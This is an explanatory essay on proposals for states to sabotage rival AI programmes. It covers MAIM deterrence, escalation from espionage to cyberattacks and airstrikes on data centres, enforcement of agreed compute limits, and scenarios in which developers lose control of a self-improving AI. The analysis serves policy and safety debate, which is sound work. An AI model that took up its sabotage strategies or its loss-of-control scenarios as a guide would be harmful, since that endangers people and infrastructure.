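# Preventive sabotage of rival AI programmes: covert attacks and strikes on data centres as a deterrent

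## What is proposed and the ideas it rests on

In preventive sabotage of a rival's AI programme, one state damages another state's most advanced AI project, or threatens to, to keep it from building a system that could overturn the balance of power or escape human control. The sabotage can be covert or open. Hackers might quietly spoil the work or visibly disable a data centre's equipment. In the most extreme case, a government might use missiles or drones, which strategists call a kinetic attack.

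Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the best-known version of the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name modelled on nuclear doctrine. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They describe a standoff in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project.

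Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. That is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across a wide range of tasks. A state that built superintelligence and kept control of it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist, even one with nuclear weapons. If the state lost control of it, everybody would be in danger. They argue that a rival has reason to stop the project in either case, so it does not need to know which outcome is coming.

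A modest lead in AI could become overwhelming through an "intelligence recursion", in which fully autonomous AI systems research and design their successors. If that made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over MAIM, Delaney breaks the argument into three steps. First, China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. Second, China would therefore attack American AI development. Third, the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney uses the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur for simplicity, but notes that the logic fits any pair of rivals. He adds that Russia might have more reason to attack than China, since Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI.

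He also separates two claims that critics have sometimes treated as one. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the standoff is already the default, which is a prediction about how states behave, and they advise governments to work to keep it stable. A reader can accept the prediction but reject the advice.

### What there is to attack

The most advanced AI depends on a great deal of heavy equipment. Companies train their largest models on specialised chips, gathered by the tens or hundreds of thousands in single data centres. The chips need power on the scale of a city's supply, and cooling to match. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site that Amazon and Anthropic run at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the biggest in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows at about 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas,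 at about 824. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028 if construction goes to plan.

These are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, works from satellite images, building permits and company statements, and estimates that about four in five of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Outsiders also can't tell from a site's capacity what is running there on a given day. One campus may serve ordinary customers and train several models at once, so an attack aimed at a dangerous project could also take down everyday services.

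Power is only a rough proxy for computing capacity, and Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity of any site. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit equal to the capacity of one widely used Nvidia chip. China's sites are smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and about 81,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the world record of two years earlier. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Horinger has about 18% of the power of Colossus 2, so Huawei's chips provide much less computing per megawatt.

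These buildings house training runs, the long computations that produce models. For the largest models, a run takes weeks or months. It produces a set of model weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Bombing a data centre does not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere, so an attacker who wants to stop a model from existing has to act before the run ends. An attacker who only wants to catch up could steal the weights instead.

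A project also needs people and supplies. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, who list chips, electricity, water, data and a skilled workforce as the resources that a rival could try to degrade. The whole proposal depends on how much an attack would harm the victim, but the model is qualitative and doesn't measure this.

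Chip supply is a special case because governments already restrict it legally. American export controls limit what Chinese laboratories can buy, and Chinese manufacturers cannot yet make up the shortfall, largely because they are short of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its chip output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

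Help Net Security reports that in March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, causing outages across the region. Iran later threatened a 30-billion-dollar Stargate site in the Emirates but did not strike it. The episode shows that a state at war will treat data centres as targets, but it is poor evidence about preventive sabotage, which would take place in peacetime, between great powers, to stop a particular project.

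### How far apart the United States and China are

How strongly either side fears the other's project depends partly on how far apart they are, and estimates of that gap differ. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.

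By other measures, the gap has looked close to zero. The top American model led by 2.7% in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's report on Stanford's AI Index. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding (building what users see on a web page). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the release as a reset of the race.

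Kimi K3 did less well in government tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. On 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so 20 times on average. The tests were preliminary and covered only cyber skills, but those skills bear more directly on national security than making web pages does.

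In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind their competitors, and that export controls were among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

A fair reading of this evidence is that publicly released American models lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. The lead inside the laboratories is probably longer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months because American companies often hold back their best models, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. It also reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about sixteen times the computing power of their Chinese counterparts, which should give them a lead of about thirteen months. The institute thinks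 Chinese laboratories close half of that gap by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

On these figures, an attack that delays the leader by a few weeks would not change who is ahead, so a laggard that wants to catch up would have to cause a delay of many months or repeated short ones. And if half of China's position comes from following closely behind American models, an attack that stopped American progress would eventually remove a source of China's own progress.

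### Deterrence, prevention and the nuclear comparison

To deter somebody is to talk them out of an act by changing what they expect to follow from it. Deterrence by punishment threatens to make the act costly, as when a state promises to bomb the cities of anyone who invades. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as strong border defences do. Suppose that an AI project would be worth $V$ to a state if it succeeded, that it has a probability $p$ of success, that it costs $C$, and that the state expects a penalty $H$ from its rivals for trying. A government that calculates coolly goes ahead only if

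$$pV - C - H > 0.$$

Threatening punishment raises the penalty, $H$, while denial lowers the chance of success, $p$. AI is a hard case because the value of the prize, $V$, may be enormous. If the prize is dominance over every other state, even a small chance of winning it could justify the attempt, so the threatened sabotage must look very likely to work or be backed by a heavy penalty.

MAIM relies mostly on denial, since its central threat is to stop a rival's AI project from ever finishing. It also involves some punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps in a conflict, and at the top a state might threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

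Strategists also distinguish preventive from pre-emptive action. A state strikes pre-emptively when it thinks an attack is imminent, for example because an army is massing at its border. It strikes preventively when it expects a danger later, usually because it believes that waiting will make things worse. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They use both words for attacks on AI projects, but "preventive" is more accurate because a training run is not an attack. One could argue that a strike in the last stage of an intelligence recursion would be closer to pre-emption, because the danger would be days away and irreversible.

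MAIM is modelled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which neither of two nuclear powers dares to attack because the victim could still destroy the attacker in return. This requires a second-strike capability, meaning that enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to inflict unbearable damage. States have secured it by putting missiles in submarines, in hardened silos and on mobile launchers. If one side's weapons might not survive, that side has a reason to fire them in a crisis before they are destroyed, and its rival has a reason to attack first while they are vulnerable.

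Part of the fear of superintelligence is that it might remove a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that finds submarines in a "transparent ocean", pinpoints mobile launchers, or makes missile defence work. The main doubt, which Delaney records, is that nuclear forces can keep their command systems off outside networks, and that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal would probably miss some of it and could leave dozens of warheads ready for launch. If that doubt is sound, a rival has less to fear from falling behind and less reason to sabotage the leader.

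MAIM borrows MAD's name and its idea of shared vulnerability, but MAD threatens retaliation for an attack that has already happened, while MAIM threatens to stop a project that has not yet harmed anyone. A nuclear power can carry out its threat after the missiles land if its second-strike forces survive. A state that relies on MAIM has to act before its rival succeeds, because a rival with superintelligence might be beyond its reach. It must therefore judge an unfinished project from outside, with a risk of getting it wrong.

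The two arrangements also differ in what must stay exposed. MAD is more stable when each side's weapons are protected but its cities remain vulnerable, which is why the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Under MAIM, the AI projects themselves must remain open to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to harden their data centres, that is, not to protect them so that attacks fail or do less damage, because hardening would weaken the threat. They describe MAIM as adding a vulnerability to the nuclear one, so the United States and China would still be able to destroy each other if either sabotaged the other's AI projects.

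### Four positions

People who take these dangers seriously have drawn four different conclusions about sabotage.

- Deterrence by threatened sabotage: states should make it known that they will disable any project that bids for dominance or risks a loss of control, so that nobody dares to complete one.
- Enforcement of an agreed limit: states should settle on a ceiling for AI development by treaty and keep force as a last resort against whoever breaks through it.
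- Stopping a rival from being first: a state should be ready to sabotage a competitor in order to protect its own security or its own lead, with or without an agreement.
- Restraint with resilience: states should leave one another's projects alone and put their effort into withstanding whatever a rival's AI, or a rival's sabotage, might do to them.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject two alternatives to their own proposal. They think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and states would break a treaty that had neither verification nor enforcement. This objection does not apply to a treaty that has both. They also reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, has suggested. They argue that such a project would be easy to detect by satellite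 and that China would not wait for it to succeed.

An attack on a data centre could be meant to deter a rival, support a treaty or win the race, and the victim could not tell which from the damage. The attacker's own AI programme would be better evidence of its aim. Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, but that an offer by China to limit its own development in return would make a negotiated slowdown easier for Washington to accept.

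## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that has fallen behind a rival close to superintelligence stands to lose whether or not the rival keeps control of the system, so it has reason to disable the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the leader will expect its rivals to do this and so will not dare to race.

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which they published in TIME the same week as the paper, asks American readers to imagine that China is ahead. If Beijing were on the verge of superintelligence, they write, Washington might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, whether or not it thought Beijing could control the result. They expect Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin to think the same way about an American project.

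### Why a rival would act

The argument depends on AI quickly turning into military power. In the podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks described how a small lead might grow. He estimated that OpenAI had about 200 researchers. Once an AI system could do their work well, he said, the company could run 100,000 copies of it, each at a hundred times human speed, and might have superintelligence about a year later. These figures are illustrative, and the copies would have to share a limited supply of chips to test their ideas.

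That September, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argued in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the pace of invention would matter more than any single weapon. States can usually live with a rival's military advantages, but a state with sole access to superintelligence could field new weapons faster than anybody could answer them. It would still face its rivals' nuclear forces. Hendrycks conceded in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), a forum post that introduced the paper, that complete power over the world would probably require a way round nuclear deterrence, which he called "a high bar".

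Developers could also lose control of an intelligence recursion, since people would oversee very little of it. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the three most cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think this might happen. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore expect even the leader's allies to be alarmed.

An American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia because, as Delaney explains, the usual international pressures could not hold a country to its word once it had won the AI race. He suggests that the United States could build a rule into its AI systems that forbids them to help overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts that Washington would accept such a tight constraint.

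One way to write down the rival's calculation is as follows. Let $p$ be the chance that the leader's project reaches superintelligence if nobody interferes, and $s$ the chance that sabotage would stop it. Let $c$ be the chance that the leader keeps control, $D$ the rival's loss if the leader then dominates it, and $R$ its loss if the system runs out of control. If $A$ is the cost of attacking, including the risk of war, sabotage pays when

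$$p\,s\,[\,cD + (1-c)R\,] > A.$$

When $D$ and $R$ are about equally terrible, $c$ makes almost no difference, so a rival need not know whether the leader would keep control. The dilemma does not determine the other terms. A government that doubts that today's methods lead to superintelligence will put $p$ close to zero, and one that expects the leader to rebuild quickly will put $s$ low. $A$ might include a nuclear war.

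### From spying to open war

The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* has five rungs, and the authors expect states to start near the bottom.

The lowest level is espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and how far it has got. Spying does no damage, but without it a state cannot tell which project to fear or when to act. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that China hardly needed to do more of it, because the United States was "basically an open book" on AI, but he thought the United States should get better at spying on foreign programmes.

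The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers interfere with a model's training so that it turns out worse than its makers expected. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Training runs often disappoint for innocent reasons, so the developer may never suspect an attack, and the attacker avoids a diplomatic crisis.

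The same secrecy makes covert sabotage a poor deterrent. A government that blames its own engineers for a failed run learns nothing about its rival's resolve and will probably try again. Covert sabotage can delay a programme, but it discourages the next attempt only if the victim discovers the sabotage or the attacker hints at it.

An open cyberattack disables a data centre's equipment or power supply in a way the victim cannot miss. It interrupts the work and shows that somebody is willing to interrupt it again.

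If cyberattacks failed, some leaders might consider a kinetic attack on the data centres or the power plants that feed them. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls such attacks "likely unnecessary", and Hendrycks said in the podcast that they would be "pretty needless", since a state could cut off a site's power without them. He may be right, but only if cyberattacks are enough to stop a determined government. If they aren't, missiles become the main threat, and the proposal is much more dangerous than the paper suggests.

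The top rung of the escalation ladder is wider hostilities. A state in dire circumstances might escalate to conventional or nuclear conflict, or threaten things its rival values that have nothing to do with AI. This is the only rung that a bunker cannot protect against. A leading state that had buried its chips could ignore an attack on the building above them, but its cities, ports and armed forces would still be vulnerable.

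### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM would have to be maintained, as nuclear deterrence was. They want governments to tell one another in advance which steps they might take and in what order. If each side knows the other is ready to disable a dangerous AI project, it is less likely to mistake a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war.

They also want states to develop better cyberattacks against AI projects. In a crisis, a government that has only missiles must choose between doing nothing and bombing a rival's territory, and cyberattacks would give it an option in between.

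Another measure is to build large data centres in remote places. Nuclear planners had a principle called city avoidance, which meant aiming weapons at the other side's military bases instead of its cities. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that AI needs an equivalent, so that a computer malfunction does not end up killing people. He was thinking partly of data centres that share a power plant with a city. An attack on the plant would also cut off the city's electricity, putting the victim's government under much more pressure to hit back. Remote siting would not help distant customers who depend on the data centre for everyday services.

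The proposal that states leave their data centres unhardened is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A state that felt safe behind a missile shield might be tempted to strike first. Similarly, a state that had fortified its AI project might be tempted to race, and its rivals might attack before the fortifications were finished. On this view, even a rumour of fortification could cause alarm, so a formal understanding against it is preferable.

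In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks recommends level 3 or 4 on a scale of security levels for AI developers, which should keep out terrorists and guard against disloyal insiders. He gives much less importance to level 5, which should keep out a superpower. He said in the podcast that the highest level of security would take many years to reach. It might also force American laboratories to dismiss their Chinese researchers or put all their staff through security clearance, and they would lose much of their talent as a result. Delaney agrees that anyone who favours MAIM should not pursue level 5, because a rival that can see into a project and disable it with a cyberattack has less need to bomb it.

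The drawback of this openness is that a foreign government able to spy on and sabotage a laboratory can also steal its model weights. Theft might reassure that government, which would no longer be so far behind. But it would also give a second government the most advanced model, and that government could then start an intelligence recursion of its own if it had enough chips.

Inspections are meant to prevent attacks on the wrong target, since outsiders cannot see what a data centre is running. Proponents think a state can use the threat of sabotage to press its rival to open a site to inspectors. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, to show that rivals sometimes accept less secrecy for the sake of stability.

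Companies and armed forces, however, do not want foreigners reading their code. Hendrycks therefore suggests that AI systems might inspect it and report only a yes or no on whether the site complies with the rules. He presents this as a subject for research. That research is important because both governments would have to trust the inspecting system.

Finally, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes stopping chip smuggling to keep large stocks of advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. Deterrence works on governments that calculate and want to survive, but not on terrorists, who may have nothing that a great power can usefully threaten. Governments would record who owns the chips, follow shipments, and watch data centres with tamper-evident cameras. Some chips could enforce security rules after only a software update. Hendrycks distinguishes these controls from denying chips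 to powerful states, which he thinks is worth considering but does not make his focus. He expects the great powers to cooperate, for the same reason that Washington wants Moscow to know where Russia's nuclear material is.

A government can take some of these measures alone, but others need at least two governments. The United States can build cyberweapons by itself, but it gains little from leaving its data centres exposed if China buries its own. The TIME article mostly calls for measures Washington can take alone: stronger cyberattack capabilities, closer surveillance of foreign programmes and a clear American threat. It describes MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and does not call for Americans to leave their own projects open to attack. A government that followed only the article would adopt the threat without the shared restraint that is supposed to make it safe.

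### The alternatives they reject

Hendrycks and colleagues compare their proposal with three others. The first is a hands-off policy, with no government restrictions on AI developers, chip sales or the release of model weights. Its supporters say that rules would slow American companies and let China win. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the policy would give terrorists the means to make biological weapons or attack power grids, and that threats against data centres cannot deter terrorists.

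Hendrycks also thinks the supporters exaggerate the burden of rules. He told Frazier and colleagues that testing a model for dangerous uses takes about a week, though he expected the trade-off to become harder once AI systems act on people's behalf. He was more worried about ignorance in government. If the CIA reported a big new Chinese project, he said, White House officials might not know how far American companies had got.

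The second alternative is a voluntary moratorium, in which states stop when their models reach a dangerous level of ability. The authors reject it because nobody could check or enforce it. Hendrycks and Khoja put this less harshly. They think wary rivals might accept a halt if they could reliably detect and stop violations.

The third is an American "Manhattan Project", in which the government would gather the country's best researchers and chips in one place and try to reach superintelligence first. Satellites would probably spot the project, and rivals would probably sabotage it. Hendrycks adds that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. Many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries, and many others would fail to get a security clearance. Protecting the project against a superpower would also take time and money away from its work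 on AI.

He also said in March 2025 that the United States could no longer count on a substantial lead over China. This reason for deterrence has since weakened, because a lead of six to nine months could matter greatly if research suddenly became much faster.

The objection about sabotage seems to apply to private companies as well. Their data centres are just as visible from space, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that most of the leading companies are planning for an intelligence recursion. They quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote that a temporary lead might become a lasting one because AI systems can help make better AI systems. A rival that would attack a government project because it was heading for superintelligence should also be willing to attack a company doing the same. A Manhattan Project would make the American government's intentions plainer, but the danger to the rival would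 be much the same either way.

### A forecast and a recommendation

Delaney distinguishes a descriptive claim (the prediction that MAIM is the default) from a normative one (the advice to keep it stable). Hendrycks and colleagues have varied on whether MAIM already exists. The abstract of their paper states that it "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, but the paper's list of questions and answers states that it "may soon exist". In the TIME article they "expect it will become the default regime" as governments recognise the possibility. In the podcast, Hendrycks said that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he didn't think China was yet paying attention to the idea.

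These statements are consistent if AI projects are already vulnerable but not yet deterred. Hendrycks and Khoja list reasons to think that the projects are vulnerable now. The data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. To be deterred, the leader must also believe that its rivals understand what superintelligence would mean for them and are ready to act on it. In March 2025 there was little sign of that.

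A reader of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* raised a related difficulty, which he credited to the writer Robert Wright. If AI is advancing as fast as the forecasts suggest, a rational adversary of the United States should already have started sabotage. The reader wondered whether adversaries were holding back because they expected to steal what American laboratories produced. They may also doubt that superintelligence is coming, or fear the American response. No state has openly stopped a rival's AI project, but some covert sabotage may have taken place without outsiders noticing.

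Delaney tried to put a number on the descriptive claim. He thought it about 70% likely that China would fear losing nearly all its power. If so, he thought it about 60% likely that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and if that happened, about 60% likely that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives

$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25.$$

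The three numbers are his personal judgements, and they are not really independent, because he points out that China would be less willing to attack if it expected a fierce response. Although he supports the general logic, he thinks MAIM is about three times more likely to fail to hold American development back in this way than to succeed, which is far from calling it the default.

Whether states should threaten sabotage depends on what would happen if they didn't. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* says it is not advocating attacks. It argues that states should be able to attack and should say so, in the hope that none will have to. One forum reader who admired much of the paper complained that it presented the outcomes it favoured as inevitable, as if to bring them about by saying so. The complaint has some force, because deterrence depends partly on what people believe. If officials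 in Washington and Beijing read that any bid for superintelligence will be met with sabotage, and plan accordingly, the prediction becomes more accurate.

Delaney compares three outcomes. The standoff could escalate into nuclear war. It could lead to a negotiated slowdown, which would give researchers more time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Or China might not interfere, and the United States would race to superintelligence alone.

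A simple calculation shows how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose that nuclear war and a runaway AI are equally bad, and that a future shared with China is as good as one led by the United States. Let $w$ be the chance that the standoff ends in nuclear war, $a_M$ the chance of solving alignment with the extra time, and $a_R$ the chance of solving it in a race. The standoff is better when

$$(1-w)\,a_M > a_R.$$

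If the extra time raised the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 70%, the standoff would be worthwhile if the risk of nuclear war stayed below about 29%. If alignment were fairly easy, and the extra time raised the chance only from 90% to 95%, the limit would be about 5%. People who agree about how states behave can therefore disagree about whether to encourage MAIM.

The recommendation also has an odd consequence. Delaney notes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want China to worry more about superintelligence than it does. An American official who took this seriously would try to alarm China about American companies.

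### The case as restated in September 2025

Several critics had responded to the paper by the autumn, and many of them said that MAIM lacked the features that made nuclear deterrence work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need those features because it relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. A state would disable a project that it saw as an imminent threat, which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They conclude that a state needs no weapons that could survive a first strike, and that the threat works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage.

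Calling the sabotage pre-emption also changes who appears to be the aggressor. Six months earlier, the TIME article had warned that a destabilising project "will provoke retaliation". Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, objected that a threat to sabotage AI development was "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that other states could treat it as an act of war. They admit that few people see it that way yet, but expect opinion to change as officials grasp the stakes. They say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

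The comparison with Iran is better evidence that states will attack a project they fear than that the threat of attack will deter one. The United States used force because threats had not persuaded Iran to give up its programme, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Hendrycks and Khoja also answer critics who think that MAIM would lead to war. They agree that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence, or panic after a sudden advance. But they say these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. On this view, states are already tempted to attack, and agreed escalation ladders and inspections would make any attack less violent.

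This is a good answer to anyone who blames MAIM for the temptation to attack, but a less convincing defence of the advice. States that followed the advice would change their behaviour by building more cyberweapons, announcing that they were ready to use them and leaving their data centres exposed. A critic can accept that the race is dangerous and still ask whether these changes make an attack more likely.

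In the restated case, Hendrycks and Khoja also claim less for MAIM. They hope it will hold off destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to something they can verify, and they think it can be useful without stopping every racer. Critics had argued that a leader loses no more if a rival sabotages its project than if it gives the project up, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a leader would still have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If rivals kept their heaviest threats for an intelligence recursion, it would also have a reason to choose slower and safer methods. And if it fortified its sites and refused all inspections, everybody would know what it was doing and could consider "sober next steps", which Hendrycks and Khoja do not describe.

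They still say that no state would race at all costs if it expected such a response. The more modest claim, that threats would slow and steer a racer, is easier to believe. But a leader that went on racing behind fortifications would produce the kind of hidden, heavily defended project that MAIM is supposed to prevent, and its rivals would have to decide whether to use greater force.

Much therefore depends on what states do with the time. Hendrycks and Khoja regard deterrence as a natural route to cooperation. The simplest forms of MAIM need no treaty, since each state can spy and threaten by itself, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They doubt that governments will hurry to set up inspections without a strong reason, and think the threat of sabotage would provide one. In time, chips that reveal their location and AI-assisted inspections could replace much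 of the early spying. Delaney thinks both sides would have reason to develop such methods, because without them each would fear that the other was about to break out in secret.

The standoff is not meant to rule out superintelligence for ever. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that states might eventually permit an intelligence recursion if several of them took part and all shared the benefits, though he thought this was a long way off. The result would be much like a treaty backed by force. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threats to come first and make the treaty possible, whereas others would agree on the limit first.

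## The case for using force to enforce an agreed limit on AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky wants states to agree on a limit and then use force against anyone who exceeds it. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article for TIME, he called on governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, with no exception for armed forces. The cap would fall as training methods improved. He wrote that members of the agreement should fear a breach of the ban more than a war between nations, and that if a country outside it built a large cluster, they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

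Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to attack a rival's project because it threatens that state. Yudkowsky supports using force to enforce an agreed limit because he expects a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everybody, whoever built it. The limit would therefore apply to American laboratories as strictly as to Chinese ones.

Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He denied this in notes added to a reprint of the article. He meant that states should be ready to destroy the data centre itself, even if it belonged to a nuclear power.

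Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the argument at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They propose making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They also say states should bomb unregistered data centres, even at the risk of nuclear war.

In his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky distinguished force used to enforce a law from other kinds of violence. According to a summary by the podcast Askwho Casts AI, he argued that stopping a single company, researcher or national data centre would not change where AI is heading, so only a worldwide treaty on specialised AI hardware could work. He was arguing against extralegal violence, but the same reasoning counts against a government that sabotages one rival while it and everyone else continue.

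### Why MIRI wants an earlier trigger

David Abecassis, a researcher at MIRI, accepts that states will act if a rival races to superintelligence. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he checks MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, its rivals must be able to see when it crosses, and both sides must know where the line is. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The penalty must outweigh what the other side would gain, and the other side's leaders must respond to incentives, though they need not be perfectly rational.

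Abecassis thinks the red line is MAIM's main weakness. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it where thousands of AI systems begin to do fully automated research. Abecassis objects that this is the last possible moment to react, and that AI systems improving AI might move too fast for anyone to stop them. Progress towards the line also comes in small steps, an approach strategists call "salami slicing". Each new model speeds up its makers' research a little more, and no single step seems worth a war.

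Drawing the line further back, at dangerous abilities, brings other difficulties. A foreign government has to judge a model's abilities from a distance, and even the developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at, for example, finding flaws in software. A model that writes better programs will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not its makers wanted that. It may also become more capable after training as people find better ways to use it.

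Hendrycks and colleagues hope that threats will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening things unrelated to dangerous AI until its rival let inspectors in. That would be blackmail, which governments have reason to resist, and he thinks it would be unprecedented.

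He also doubts that sabotage could stop a project. Developers watch a training run closely and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. In the war games he cites, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not seen a game in which cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and a game can only reflect what its designers and players believe about sabotage.

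If attacks only cause delay, rivals would have to threaten targets beyond AI, which would make a wider war more likely. One point in MAIM's favour, according to Abecassis, is that leaders often dislike risk and may give up a project that will probably fail, even when the expected gain justifies trying.

His main change is to move the trigger much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals can see a data centre from space, and a chip factory takes years to build, so they would have longer to notice and respond. But everybody would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI, because states would be preventing its development altogether instead of interrupting the last stage.

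An earlier red line is easier to see but harder to announce, because both countries have already crossed it. Any limit low enough to prevent the training of leading models would be far below the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, and further below that of the American sites. A government that declared such a limit by itself would have to attack existing data centres or explain why they, and first of all its own, were exempt. The limit becomes practical only once the states that own the chips agree what to do with them.

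### Sabotage as a stage on the way to an agreement

Abecassis's colleagues Barnett and Scher (2025) considered whether threats could keep AI at a safe level in the meantime. Their *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In one, "Threat of Sabotage", which closely resembles MAIM, each state keeps its own AI development slow because it expects its rivals to disrupt anything more ambitious.

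Such a standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can disrupt it, conditions Barnett and Scher call visibility and sabotage capability. They think both are probably high today, because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips. Visibility would fall if a little extra training could make an existing model dangerous, and sabotage capability would fall if the victim learned from each attack how to block the next one.

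How much of either is enough depends on the breakout time, which is how long a state would need to move secretly from a permitted level of AI to a dangerous one. If rivals need a time $T_d$ to detect the attempt and $T_s$ to stop it, and the breakout time is $T_b$, the standoff holds when

$$T_d + T_s < T_b.$$

States could work on all three. They could let one another monitor their projects and agree not to put data centres in bunkers or submarines. They could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres or chip factories, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required navies to scrap warships. But if AI can already automate AI research, the breakout time might be very short even with few chips. States might then have to delete those systems, and Barnett and Scher think the deletion would be difficult to verify.

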